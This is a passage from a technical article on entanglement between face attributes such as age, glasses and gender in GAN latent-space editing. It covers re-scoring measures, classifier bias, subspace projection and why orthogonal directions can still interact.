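Floors and ceilings on the scores are a more likely cause. An edit towards youth can remove glasses only from faces that have them. If one face in twenty has glasses, the average glasses score cannot fall by more than about 0.05, however strong the entanglement, and the measured −0.04 is close to that limit. Similarly, if four faces in five already count as young, the average young score can rise by only 0.2 but fall by 0.8.

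The results for StyleGAN fit this account, because more of its faces have glasses that an edit towards youth can remove. In StyleGAN's Z space, Doubinsky and colleagues found that editing glasses had a side effect of 0.19 on age, and editing age had a side effect of 0.12 on glasses (ignoring signs). This gap is much smaller than PGGAN's, where the figures were 0.29 and 0.04. In StyleGAN's W space they were 0.09 and 0.11, so the asymmetry had almost disappeared.

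This doesn't quite settle the original finding, however, because Shen and colleagues' age direction runs towards old age, where the glasses score has plenty of room to rise. Rarity can still matter there. A face without glasses usually lies well short of the point where glasses appear, and a small push won't get it there. Take the same imaginary population as before, with 5% in glasses, half counted as old, and a cosine of 0.38:

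| Length of the move | Share counted as old, after moving towards glasses | Share in glasses, after moving towards old age |
|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 50% | 5% |
| 1 unit | 65% | 10% |
| 3 units | 87% | 31% |

For a 1-unit move, the effect on age is nearly three times the effect on glasses, even though the geometry is symmetric. For a 3-unit move, the gap narrows, and the rise in glasses from 5% to 31% is substantial. Rarity therefore explains the asymmetry of short edits fairly well, but something else probably contributes to the asymmetry of longer ones.

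A small side effect on a rare attribute is weak evidence of independence. Re-scoring also averages signed changes, so if an edit made half of the faces look more masculine and the other half less masculine by the same amount, the gender entry would be zero even though every face had changed.

### Attribute Dependency

Re-scoring with a fixed step also makes weak directions look less entangled than they are, because a direction that changes almost nothing has almost no side effects. In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman proposed Attribute Dependency, which instead compares side effects at equal amounts of change in the target attribute.

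Chen and colleagues applied it to InterFaceGAN's directions in StyleGAN2. They worked with logits, the classifier's raw outputs before it squeezes them into probabilities, so the limits at 0 and 1 are less of a problem. The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Pick codes whose faces lie near the classifier's own dividing line for the target attribute, and move each one along the direction in 9 equal steps.
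2. At each step, take the absolute change in the target's logit and divide it by that logit's standard deviation over the population. Call this x.
3. Do the same for every other attribute and average the results. Call this y.
4. Sort the measurements into bins by x, from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25, and plot the average y in each bin.

A high curve means strong entanglement. The curves for two methods are comparable even if one method's directions are much stronger, because the standard deviations account for the units and x accounts for the strength of the edit.

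In the linear-Gaussian model, the curve would be a straight line through zero, with a slope equal to the average absolute cosine between the target's normal and the others. This average depends on which attributes are included. With PGGAN's cosines, the average for eyeglasses is 0.45 over age and gender, but adding pose and smile lowers it to 0.25, even though the direction and its side effects are the same. An Attribute Dependency figure therefore means little without the list of attributes, and a modest average can hide one severe side effect. A full re-scoring table is more informative about whether adding glasses also makes a face look older.

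Using absolute changes prevents opposite side effects from cancelling out, but it also counts random variation in the scores as entanglement. Logits can also change without any visible change in the picture. For example, if a classifier's confidence that a face has no glasses drops from extremely high to very high, y will rise.

### The classifier as judge

All of these measures depend on the attribute classifier. If it confuses glasses with age, so will they.

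Such confusion would not be surprising, because glasses and age are correlated in CelebA, and a network trained to predict "young" can lower its error by treating glasses as a sign of age. Adding glasses to a face would then raise its age score, and re-scoring would show a side effect on age even though only the glasses had changed.

This could also explain some of the asymmetry. Glasses are much easier to judge than age, so a classifier is much more likely to use glasses when estimating age than to use wrinkles when detecting glasses. The error would then run mostly from glasses to age, the direction in which PGGAN's side effect is large. No experiment described here separates this effect from the effect of rarity.

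Doubinsky and colleagues acknowledge that classifier bias can affect both the labels used to find a direction and the scores used to evaluate it. They kept only classifiers that were more than 80% accurate, and they argue that the results on FFHQ show that classifiers trained on a smaller dataset transfer quite well. Neither point rules out this bias. A classifier can label most faces correctly by using glasses as a clue to age, and it can do the same on a new dataset, where glasses and age also go together. A second classifier for the evaluation would help only if it were trained on data without that correlation.

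The visual checks are only partly independent of the classifiers. If an age classifier counts people in glasses as old, the average of the faces it labels "old" will show glasses too, so Fard and colleagues' picture has the same problem. Pictures of individual edits are better evidence because a viewer can ignore the glasses. In the examples that Shen and colleagues show for PGGAN, faces that gained glasses also changed visibly in age and gender, so at least some of the side effect is real. Researchers could find out how much by pasting the same glasses onto unedited faces, measuring how far the age score rises, and subtracting that amount from the measured side effect.

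## Removing one attribute from another by projection

If the eyeglasses direction has a component along the age direction, the obvious fix is to subtract that component. Shen and colleagues do this with the boundary normals they have already fitted, so they need no new images or retraining. They call this "conditional manipulation", and the general name is subspace projection.

### Subtracting one normal

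Let n₁ be the normal of the attribute to edit and n₂ the normal of the attribute to protect. The projected direction is

p = n₁ − (n₁·n₂)n₂

To see what it does, take its dot product with n₂. Since n₂ has length 1,

p·n₂ = n₁·n₂ − (n₁·n₂)(n₂·n₂) = n₁·n₂ − n₁·n₂ = 0

In the linear model, the score for attribute 2 is λ₂n₂·z. Moving the code by αp adds αλ₂(p·n₂), which is zero, so the protected score does not change for any face or any α.

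Moving along p still changes the score for attribute 1, but more slowly. If c is the cosine n₁·n₂, p has length √(1 − c²). With gender projected out of PGGAN's age normal (c = 0.49), that length is 0.872. A copy of the InterFaceGAN code on Hugging Face rescales p to length 1, so that α still measures how far the latent code moves. One unit along the rescaled direction then raises the age score 0.872 times as much as one unit along the original normal. To get the same change in age score, an editor has to move the latent code 15% farther.

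Among all directions that leave gender unchanged, the projected direction p gives the largest change in age per unit moved. The original age normal is n₁ = p + cn₂, so u·n₁ = u·p for any unit vector u perpendicular to n₂. This product is at most the length of p, and it reaches that value when u points along p.

The two projected directions for a pair of attributes are not at right angles to each other. Removing gender from age gives n₁ − cn₂, removing age from gender gives n₂ − cn₁, and the cosine between these directions is −c, which is −0.49 for PGGAN. Each edit still leaves the other attribute's score unchanged in the linear model, because it is perpendicular to that attribute's boundary normal. The angle between the two edits doesn't affect this.

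### Protecting several attributes at once

With more than one attribute to protect, Shen and colleagues subtract the projection of n₁ onto the plane that the protected normals span. If those normals are the columns of a matrix C, the formula becomes

p = n₁ − C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀn₁

The inverse in the middle accounts for the overlap among the protected normals themselves. For PGGAN's eyeglasses direction, the relevant cosines are 0.38 with age, 0.52 with gender, and 0.49 between age and gender. Subtracting a copies of the age normal and b copies of the gender normal leaves nothing along either if

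a + 0.49b = 0.38

0.49a + b = 0.52

The solution is a = 0.165 and b = 0.439. The remaining vector has length 0.842.

Subtracting 0.38 of the age normal and 0.52 of the gender normal, the two overlaps, without solving the equations removes too much. The age and gender normals share a component, so removing either one also removes some of the other. The result has a component of 0.38 − 0.38 − 0.52 × 0.49, or about −0.25, on age, and likewise about −0.19 on gender. Adding glasses would then make the face younger and more feminine. Adding three times this vector moves a face from the middle of the age ranking to about the 22nd percentile.

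Subtracting one normal after the other doesn't fix this either. Removing age first, and then the remaining overlap with gender, leaves an overlap of −0.16 with age, while the opposite order leaves −0.06 with gender. The code on Hugging Face avoids the problem by solving for all the coefficients together.

In the linear model, the coefficients 0.165 and 0.439 are also the weights that best predict a face's position along the eyeglasses normal from its positions along the age and gender normals. The prediction accounts for 29% of the variation. The projected direction keeps the other 71%, and its length, 0.842, is the square root of that share. Protecting another attribute cannot reduce the share that the protected attributes predict, so the projected direction either gets shorter or stays the same length.

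### What projection does to measured edits

Shen and colleagues' evidence for projection consists of example images. In one PGGAN example, aging a face also made it look male until they removed the gender component from the age direction. In another, they added glasses using a direction with the age and gender components removed. They also used projection to keep glasses from appearing as faces aged in StyleGAN's Z space. They report re-scoring results only for edits made without projection.

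Doubinsky and colleagues supplied the missing measurements by editing 2,000 PGGAN codes along each direction, then repeating the test after using projection to remove the other three directions from each one. In the table below, a negative change in the young score again means that the faces looked older.

| Edit | Projected? | Glasses score | Male score | Smile score | Young score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
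| Add glasses | No | 0.39 | 0.34 | −0.06 | −0.29 |
| Add glasses | Yes | 0.27 | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| Make more masculine | No | 0.09 | 0.50 | −0.06 | −0.22 |
| Make more masculine | Yes | 0.00 | 0.41 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Make younger | No | −0.04 | −0.31 | −0.07 | 0.15 |
| Make younger | Yes | −0.02 | −0.11 | −0.04 | 0.13 |

The gender edit improved most, keeping four-fifths of its effect and losing nearly all of its influence on age and glasses. The glasses edit became much cleaner, but some of the apparent improvement came from the edit also becoming weaker. Its raw side effect on gender fell by 71%, but the side effect per point of glasses score gained fell by 58%, from 0.87 to 0.37. For age, the raw drop was 66% and the drop per point was 50%. The youth edit still changed the gender score almost as much as the age score.

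Doubinsky and colleagues give the size of the move as 0.2, which cannot be in the units used so far. If one face in twenty wears glasses, a move of 0.2 in those units would raise the share to only about 7%. They may have first scaled the codes to length 1, in which case 0.2 would correspond to about 4.5 of the earlier units. The comparison between projected and unprojected edits does not depend on the unit, as long as both moved the codes equally far.

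On that assumption, the cosines that Shen and colleagues measured predict how much of the target effect should survive:

| Edit | Predicted to survive | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 84% | 69% |
| Gender | 79% | 82% |
| Smile | 99% | 97% |
| Age | 85% | 87% |

Three of the four predictions are close, even though the cosines come from different fitted directions and a different classifier. The exception is glasses, and a good part of that gap arises because glasses are rare. Only 5% of faces wear glasses at the start, so raising the share by 39 percentage points requires shifting the faces by about 1.49 units. A shift 84% as long raises it by only 30 points, because many faces stop just short of the threshold. The measured increase was 27 points.

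The results for StyleGAN's Z space were similar but weaker. Projection cut the glasses edit's side effect on gender from 0.23 to 0.12 and on age from −0.19 to −0.08, but it also reduced the intended effect on glasses from 0.36 to 0.27. After projection, the youth edit changed the gender and age scores by the same amount, 0.15. The smile edit's small side effect on glasses went from 0.03 to −0.04, so projection reversed it instead of removing it.

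In *Hijack-GAN*, Wang, Yu and Fritz (2020) judged projected InterFaceGAN edits on PGGAN more harshly. They edited one of four attributes while protecting the other three, and considered the edits ineffective, citing a smile that changed when they edited the glasses. Doubinsky and colleagues measured an average smile change of only −0.02 for the same kind of edit. Both findings can be right, because opposite changes in individual images cancel out when the re-scoring results are averaged.

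Projection did not seem to reduce image quality. On StyleGAN, Wang and colleagues computed the Fréchet inception distance, a measure of how far a set of generated images differs statistically from real ones. It was 26.7 for ordinary InterFaceGAN edits, 21.5 for projected edits and 11.1 for unedited images (lower is better). Weaker edits would tend to score better anyway, so this is little evidence that projection itself improves image quality.

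### Why some of the side effect remains

The linear model predicts zeros where Doubinsky and colleagues measured 0.10 and −0.10, probably in part because they fitted each normal to only 1,000 codes. Projection removes the component along the fitted gender normal, but the side effect on gender depends on the component along the true normal. If the cosine between the fitted and true gender normals is r, and the errors in the glasses and gender normals are unrelated, projection leaves a fraction 1 − r² of the original component along the true gender normal.

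The sampling noise calculated earlier for class-mean directions gives an r of about 0.75 with 1,000 codes, so up to 44% of the side effect could remain after projection. The measured remainders were 29% for gender and 34% for age. With the 14,000 codes that InterFaceGAN uses, r rises to about 0.97 and the fraction drops to 6%. The estimate is rough, partly because normals fitted to the same codes share some of their errors, which reduces the remainder. But it suggests that noise alone could produce remainders of about the measured size, which would be easy to check by repeating the test with more codes.

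Noise is probably only part of the explanation. Projection keeps n₂·z fixed, but for PGGAN's gender attribute that distance accounts for only about three-quarters of the variation in the score. The rest depends on the code in ways that one normal cannot describe. By Stein's lemma, a tiny step in Z perpendicular to the true gender normal would still leave the average gender score unchanged. A long step might change it, because the direction in which the score increases fastest may change along the way.

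Wang and colleagues tested whether directions that vary from face to face work better than fixed ones. They trained a small network to predict attribute scores from latent codes and used its gradients to recompute the target and protected directions at every step. Each step goes as far as possible towards the target while staying at right angles to the protected directions, which is essentially the constraint described above. In their examples, this preserved the other attributes better than InterFaceGAN's fixed projection, especially on PGGAN.

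Wang and colleagues also measured how well each method's directions predicted the change in the classifier's output. For age, the average error was 2.11 with InterFaceGAN's fixed normal and 1.31 with the recomputed directions. For smile, the fixed normal was better, at 1.55 against 2.03. The fixed normal's error did not consistently grow with distance from the starting point, although Wang and colleagues had expected it to. For glasses, it rose from 1.76 within 1 unit to 3.64 between 2 and 3 units, then fell to 1.48. For gender, it fell throughout.

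Han, Yang and Fu (2021), in *Disentangled Face Attribute Editing via Instance-Aware Latent Space Search*, came closer to isolating the projection step. They kept InterFaceGAN's normal for the target attribute, but for the direction to subtract, they replaced the protected attribute's fixed normal with the gradient of its classifier score at the particular face. They edited faces by increasing amounts and plotted the share that kept the protected attribute against the share that had acquired the target attribute. The average area under these curves, where 1 would be perfect, rose from 0.866 to 0.900.

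A single protected normal seems to miss something that varies between faces. However, Han and colleagues worked in W, where the fixed normals are nearly at right angles and ordinary projection subtracts little, so the gain may be larger there than in Z. They computed the scores with different classifiers from the ones that supplied the gradients, but all the classifiers were trained on CelebA.

Errors in the classifier can also distort the projected direction, and re-scoring the edited images with the same classifier will not reveal this. Suppose the age classifier gives faces with glasses a higher age score. Projection then produces a direction that adds glasses while keeping the age score constant. To offset the increase from the glasses, that direction must also remove real signs of age, such as wrinkles, so the face looks younger even though its score is unchanged.

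### Attributes without a classifier, and directions that overlap too much

Projection protects only attributes that someone has named and that have a classifier. When Shen and colleagues edited a PGGAN face's gender while protecting eyeglasses and age, the hair merged with the background. Changing gender changes hair, and neither protected attribute contained information about the boundary between hair and background. They suggest training a background predictor and adding its normal as another condition. That might well fix this defect, but someone has to notice each defect first and find labels for it.

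The same difficulty arises in concept erasure, which removes information about one concept from a network's internal representations. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) point out in *MANCE* that the other concepts erasure might damage are usually unknown, so a method cannot list them as constraints. Their method therefore changes a representation only along directions in which nearby representations of natural inputs already vary. In tests on representations of text and CelebA photographs, it removed the target concept with less damage to other attributes than comparable unrestricted changes did. The method does not need a list of protected attributes, but it also does not guarantee that any particular one stays fixed.

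Strong overlap is a separate problem. As the cosine between two normals approaches 1, the projected direction shrinks towards nothing, and the code has to travel farther for the same effect:

| Cosine between the normals | Length left after projection | Move needed to match a 3-unit edit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.85 | 3.5 units |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 5.0 units |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 6.9 units |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 9.6 units |

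The last two moves go well past the 5 units within which almost all random codes lie, so the face may become badly distorted before the target attribute has changed enough. When projection leaves only a short remainder, sampling errors also make up a larger share of it. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that projection cannot easily separate two attributes that share a subspace, but they say this rarely happens in a space with so many dimensions. That is true of random directions, but attribute directions are not random. Still, none of the pairs they measured comes near 0.8.

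Some overlap may also be worth keeping. In *Controlled Face Manipulation and Synthesis for Data Augmentation*, Kirchner, Gudi and colleagues (2026) use projection to edit individual facial muscle movements in a diffusion autoencoder, a different kind of face generator with a built-in encoder. Smiling often raises the cheeks and pulls up the corners of the mouth together. Projection removed this link completely, whereas fitting the directions with the other movements' labels as extra inputs kept a mild, physically plausible amount of it. Projection can also weaken an edit where attributes genuinely overlap, so Kirchner and colleagues chose by trial and error which directions to project off.

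Projecting away an eyeglasses direction learned from CelebA suppressed stray glasses that had appeared during some expression edits. In a comparison of the edited faces with real photographs of the same people making the intended expression, using the other movements' labels raised the average similarity from 0.8125 to 0.8233, where 1 means identical. Adding projection raised it to 0.8300, a small gain given standard errors of about 0.003 on each figure.

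## Why orthogonal directions can still be entangled

Projection subtracts the overlap between two directions, so it has no effect when they are orthogonal. Shen and colleagues found that almost all the boundary normals they fitted in StyleGAN's W space were orthogonal to one another, including those for age and eyeglasses, yet making faces older still added glasses. Projecting out the glasses normal barely changed the age normal, so they used projection only in Z.

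Their re-scoring results for W show how narrow the remaining problem is:

| Edit in W | Change in age score | Change in male score | Change in glasses score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make older | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Make more masculine | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Add glasses | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.41 |

Age and gender hardly affect each other here. The only large side effect is that ageing adds glasses, whereas in PGGAN adding glasses affected age more than the reverse. Classifier error is an unlikely explanation, because an age classifier that treats glasses as a sign of age would inflate the effect of glasses on age (0.09), not the effect of ageing on glasses (0.20). The glasses are also plainly visible in the example images.

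Shen and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that W sometimes encodes attributes that occur together in the training photographs as a single coupled "style", so the age direction changes both age and glasses. The second, from the journal version, is that linear boundaries may be inaccurate in W because its codes follow a more complicated distribution than a Gaussian.

Attributing the entanglement to a coupled style mostly restates the puzzle. If the glasses score were linear and the glasses normal pointed in the direction that raises it, no direction orthogonal to the normal could add glasses. The age direction can add them only if the normal misses some way of producing them. W's boundaries separated faces better than Z's did, so any inaccuracy that allows this must lie in using the boundaries as editing directions, not as classifiers.

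### When codes vary more along some axes than others

A fitted direction can be misleading even if the attribute is perfectly linear. Take a latent space with just two coordinates, w₁ and w₂, which vary independently and normally around zero. In Z both would have a variance of 1. Here w₁ has a variance of 4 and w₂ a variance of 1. Suppose the two attribute scores are

age = w₁ + 4w₂

glasses = −w₁ + 4w₂

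A score's gradient is the direction in which the score rises fastest. For every face, the gradient is (1, 4) for age and (−1, 4) for glasses.

Now compute the class-mean directions. With Gaussian codes, the average code of old faces minus the average code of young faces is proportional to the covariance between each coordinate and the age score. When the coordinates are independent, that means multiplying each entry of the gradient by the variance of its coordinate:

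age direction = (4 × 1, 1 × 4) = (4, 4)

glasses direction = (4 × −1, 1 × 4) = (−4, 4)

Their dot product is −16 + 16 = 0, so they are at right angles. But moving a code by (4, 4) has these effects:

change in age = 4 + 4 × 4 = 20

change in glasses = −4 + 4 × 4 = 12

Every face gains 12 points of glasses for 20 points of age, and projection has nothing to subtract.

If both variances were 1, the class-mean directions would be the gradients, and their cosine of 15/17, or about 0.88, would make the overlap obvious. Projecting the glasses direction out of the age direction would then give a multiple of (4, 1). Moving the code by (4, 1) raises the age score by 8 and leaves the glasses score unchanged. This is also true with unequal variances, because the scores are the same functions of the code. The original example therefore has a clean edit, but projecting one class-mean direction out of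 the other doesn't produce it.

Whitening the coordinates (rescaling them to equal variance) before fitting does find it. The whitened directions have a cosine of 0.6, and projecting and converting back gives (4, 1) again.

For general gradients a and b and a covariance matrix Σ, the class-mean directions are Σa and Σb. The angle between them depends on aᵀΣ²b, while the side effect depends on aᵀΣb. The two quantities are equal when Σ is the identity matrix, as in Z. Otherwise, either can be zero when the other is not.

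The quantity aᵀΣb is also the covariance of the two scores among randomly generated faces. In this model, moving along a class-mean age direction therefore adds glasses whenever older generated faces tend to wear them, whatever the angle between a and b. In the example, the scores have a correlation of 0.6, which matches the 12-point rise in the glasses score for every 20 points of age.

### Whether W is like this

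No one has measured this mechanism in StyleGAN, but W does have the uneven spread it requires. In *Improved StyleGAN Embedding* (2020), Zhu, Abdal and colleagues examined a million W codes from StyleGAN2 and found heavily skewed coordinates. Part of the skew comes from the last step of the mapping network, which multiplies negative numbers by 0.2 and leaves positive ones unchanged. When they undid that step, they got bell-shaped but correlated coordinates, which they then whitened.

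To check the result, they generated faces from codes drawn from a normal distribution in the whitened space. The Fréchet inception distance was 3.28, close to StyleGAN2's own 2.81. Codes drawn from a normal distribution fitted directly to W gave 76.63. Formal tests still rejected normality after the last step was undone, so the match is only approximate. Wulff and Torralba (2020), in *Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space*, also found W "highly irregular" but close to a correlated Gaussian after reversing the same step.

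Neither team looked at attribute gradients, and uneven spread alone doesn't make two directions orthogonal. The example depends on a particular arrangement of gradients and variances.

The example also describes class-mean directions better than it describes InterFaceGAN's normals. A support vector machine trained on many codes with a heavy penalty for errors would recover the true gradient (1, 4), because the age score separates the two classes perfectly. With a very light penalty, it would return the class-mean direction (4, 4). InterFaceGAN's normals presumably lie between these two directions.

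The gender scores are a stronger reason to doubt the covariance mechanism. If the normals in W behaved like class means, ageing would change every attribute that correlates with age in the generated faces. Gender appears to be one of these, since Doubinsky and colleagues found that a youth edit in StyleGAN's Z space changed the gender score as much as the age score, even after projection. Z and W describe the same population of faces, so the correlation should also hold in W, yet ageing there changed the gender score by only 0.03. The covariance mechanism may contribute to the glasses problem, but it doesn't explain why ageing adds glasses and barely changes gender.

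### Decoding weights and generating patterns

The difference between a gradient and a class-mean direction is well known in neuroscience, where researchers train linear classifiers to read mental states from brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues warned against treating a classifier's weights as a map of where the signal is (*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, 2013).

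Their simplest example has two measurement channels. The first records the signal of interest plus a heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. The best way to recover the signal is to subtract the second channel from the first, which gives the weights (1, −1). The weights have equal magnitude, although the second channel contains none of the signal. The activation pattern, which describes how the signal appears in each channel, is (1, 0).

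For a single signal, Haufe and colleagues convert weights w into a pattern using the covariance matrix Σ of the recordings:

pattern ∝ Σw

The same multiplication turned the gradient (1, 4) into the class-mean direction (4, 4). Weights and patterns point the same way if the channels are uncorrelated and have equal variance, as in Z.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, applied the idea to image classifiers. They inserted artificial features into images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and took the resulting change in a network's activations as the feature's true direction. They then compared this direction with an SVM's weights and with the difference between class means. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, and on all three datasets, the class-mean difference was closer to the true direction, although the SVM separated the images better.

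Pahde and colleagues' experiment does not show that class means are better for editing faces, because cause and effect run the opposite way in a GAN. In their experiment, the timestamp changed the activations, so the pattern was the right description. In a GAN, the code determines the face. The gradient gives the effect of changing the code, while the class-mean difference describes how the codes of old and young faces happen to differ. That difference includes whatever correlates with the label, and Pahde and colleagues leave separating correlated concepts to future work.

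The class-mean direction does have an advantage for editing when codes are Gaussian. It raises the target score by a given amount with the smallest departure from typical codes, measured in standard deviations. In the two-coordinate example, raising the age score by one standard deviation takes a move of 1 standard deviation along (4, 4), but 1.25 along the clean direction (4, 1). The clean edit leads towards old faces without glasses, which are rarer. The extra 25% seems acceptable for an edit that doesn't add glasses.

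### When the gradient changes from face to face

Glasses and age may instead be linked in a way that no single direction describes. To isolate this cause, take two independent coordinates, u and v, both with a variance of 1, and let

age = v

glasses = u + max(0, v − 1)

Age has no effect on the glasses score until v exceeds 1, as it does for the oldest 16% of faces. Above 1, each additional unit of v raises the score by one unit.

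The linear direction that best fits the glasses score over all faces is the average gradient. The slope along v is 1 for 16% of faces and 0 for the rest, so this direction is (1, 0.16). Its cosine with the age direction is also about 0.16, which looks close to independence. (Fitting to the most extreme faces only, as InterFaceGAN does, would give a somewhat larger overlap.) Here is what happens to a face that starts at u = 0 and ages by 3 units:

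| Starting age, v | Final age | Change in glasses, no projection | Change in glasses, with projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 3 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

Projection applies the same correction of −0.5 to every face, which is too little for the older faces and unnecessary for the youngest. Projection removes only the linear part of a relationship, as Chen and colleagues point out when they describe directions as orthogonal but still entangled.

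The example also reproduces the asymmetry in W. Ageing a face from the middle of the range increases the glasses attribute a lot, but moving along the fitted glasses direction adds only 0.16 units of age per unit of u.

Han and colleagues observed that side effects remained after projection in W. In their examples, ageing a face still added glasses after they had made the age direction orthogonal to the glasses direction. They suggest this happens because older people in the training photographs tend to wear glasses, and because one fixed direction per attribute cannot handle a complex relationship. These reasons are compatible, since the first concerns where the link comes from and the second why projection fails to remove it.

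Several of their results support the second reason. Their method recomputes the protected attribute's gradient after every small step. When they instead kept the starting face's gradient throughout, an edit from young to old preserved the glasses attribute clearly less well. The gradient also changes along the path in the example above. At v = 0 the gradient of the glasses score is (1, 0), which has no age component, and an age component appears only after v passes 1.

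The gradient at a single face was much less useful for the target attribute. Replacing InterFaceGAN's normal with this gradient for the target attribute, while keeping the fixed normal for the protected attribute, lowered the average area under the curves from 0.866 to 0.830. A fixed direction seems good enough to produce the intended change, but protecting another attribute depends more on the individual face.

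Han and colleagues also averaged the gradients of many faces and used the result as a fixed direction. Its edits looked about as good as those made with the SVM normal. If uneven variances had pulled the SVM normals far from the gradients, the edits would probably have looked different. This evidence is weak because the comparison rests on example images and they report no angles, but it agrees with the figures for gender. Nonlinearity looks like a more important cause of the glasses problem in W than uneven variances.

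Two measurements could settle the question. The first is the angle between the average age gradient and the average glasses gradient in W. If these gradients clearly overlap, the fitted normals failed to capture the overlap. The second is the side effect at several step lengths, preferably measured in logits rather than probabilities. A linear score changes in proportion to the step, whereas the bent score above hardly changes at first and then rises quickly.

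Chen and colleagues attribute the same behaviour to where the codes lie. Most codes for old faces in StyleGAN2's W space belong to people in glasses, so a path from a young face without glasses towards old age is likely to end among them. They illustrate this by plotting the codes along two principal components, the directions of greatest variation, in a sample of faces with glasses. The age and glasses boundaries look similar in the plot. This can be consistent with the right angles that Shen and colleagues found, because directions that are orthogonal in 512 dimensions can look nearly parallel when projected onto two.

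The region for old faces without glasses is sparse but not empty. Chen and colleagues made such faces by editing only some of StyleGAN's layers, then found single W codes that reproduced them faithfully. The generator can therefore produce these faces from W, even though edits along the usual age direction tend to miss that region.

### Attributes that share parts of the face

Age and glasses both show around the eyes. Ageing makes the eyelids droop, and glasses frame or cover them. Hair similarly reflects both gender and age. An edit to the eye area or hair can therefore change two attribute scores at once, even if the person making it thinks of the attributes as unrelated.

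Shen and colleagues located some of this sharing inside StyleGAN by adding a W direction at only a few layers at a time. The table gives the change in each edit's own target score:

| Layers changed | Age edit | Gender edit | Glasses edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| 2–3 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 4–5 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 6–7 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 8–17 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
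| All | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.41 |

Glasses depend almost entirely on layers 0 to 3, which also contribute to age. Layers 4 to 7 substantially affect age but barely affect glasses. The side effect could therefore plausibly arise in layers 0 to 3, although these figures don't measure it there.

Directions that are orthogonal in W can still act on the same channels within a layer. The matrix that turns w into a layer's styles generally doesn't preserve right angles. For example, a matrix that stretches the second coordinate fourfold turns (4, 4) and (−4, 4) into (4, 16) and (−4, 16), which raises their cosine from 0 to 0.88. Chen and colleagues point out that selecting separate channels for strongly correlated attributes can also fail, because the attributes largely share their most important channels.

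Shared features alone don't solve the W puzzle. If both scores depend on the same features, their gradients with respect to the code will usually overlap, and projecting out the true gradient would reveal and remove that overlap, at least for small steps. The side effect can stay hidden only if the fitted normals differ from the gradients or the gradients vary between faces.

### What a right angle guarantees

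If a score is linear over the whole length of an edit and n is its true gradient, any move orthogonal to n leaves the score unchanged for every face, however unevenly the codes are spread. Orthogonality guarantees this only when both conditions hold.

Without linearity, only the weaker guarantee described earlier remains, for tiny steps and for the average over many faces.

If n is a class-mean direction instead of a gradient, a right angle does not guarantee that moving along n leaves the other attribute unchanged, unless the codes have equal variance in every direction, as they do in Z. Three versions of the two-coordinate example, all with variances of 4 and 1, show how much the quantities can differ. The last column gives the change in glasses per point of age when the code moves along the class-mean age direction.

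| Age and glasses gradients | Cosine between gradients | Cosine between class-mean directions | Correlation between scores | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) and (−1, 4) | 0.88 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (1, 2) and (−1, 2) | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) and (−1, 1) | 0 | −0.88 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

In the middle row, the class-mean age direction is already clean even though it isn't at right angles to the glasses direction. Projection would make it worse by turning (4, 2) into (1.6, 3.2), which adds 0.6 points of glasses for every point of age. In the bottom row, the attributes are correlated in the generated faces, but an edit along the age gradient still has no side effect because the gradients are at right angles.

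Even the full guarantee covers only the score whose gradient is n, so two limits of projection discussed earlier still apply. The classifier can score that attribute incorrectly, and attributes without a score can still change.

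## How correlations in the training photographs reach the directions

An association between age and glasses can enter or grow at several steps between the people photographed and the age direction, a vector of 512 numbers. The usual explanation for an age direction that adds glasses is that older people wear them more often, so the GAN learned the two together. But people also decide whether to keep their glasses on for a photograph, and whoever compiles a dataset chooses which photographs to keep. Labellers judge the photographs, a classifier learns from those judgements, the generator learns to imitate the photographs, and a researcher chooses which codes to fit a direction to. Some of the evidence about these steps only compares correlations, while the rest comes from experiments that changed the data, which give much better evidence of cause.

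### From people to photographs

The lens of the eye stiffens with age, so most people eventually need glasses for reading. A GAN, however, learns the association between age and glasses from its training photographs, and not everyone who needs glasses wears them in photographs.

*FairStyle* (Karakas, Dirik and colleagues, 2022) reports that attribute classifiers run on FFHQ found men with glasses in 14% of the photographs and women with glasses in 8%. Men make up 42% of the faces, so about 33% of the men wear glasses, compared with 14% of the women. Men are not more than twice as likely as women to need glasses, so most of this gap probably comes from how people choose to appear in photographs, which photographs they post, or classifier errors.

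Collecting images from the web may exaggerate other patterns too. *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) found that the rise of images online makes gender bias significantly worse. This result does not concern glasses or smiles, so it only makes a similar effect plausible for them.

### White's smile vector

White ran an online service that added smiles to photographs and removed them. It used the class-mean direction for smiling in a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generator that learns together with an encoder for turning photographs into codes. When the service removed a smile, the face also became more masculine. He traced the problem to the mix of people in CelebA:

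| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 17% | 31% | 48% |
| Not smiling | 25% | 27% | 52% |
| Total | 42% | 58% | |

By these figures, 40% of the men (17/42) and 53% of the women (31/58) smile. White's text gives 42% and 58%, which are the shares of men and women in the dataset, so he probably read the wrong row. The correlation between being male and smiling is only −0.13.

Even such a weak correlation affects the class-mean direction. Suppose that smiling shifts a face's code by S and being male shifts it by M. Men make up 35% of the smiling faces and 48% of the others, so the difference between the two averages is

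smile vector = S + (0.35 − 0.48)M = S − 0.13M

Subtracting this vector removes the smile and adds about an eighth of the difference between the average woman and the average man.

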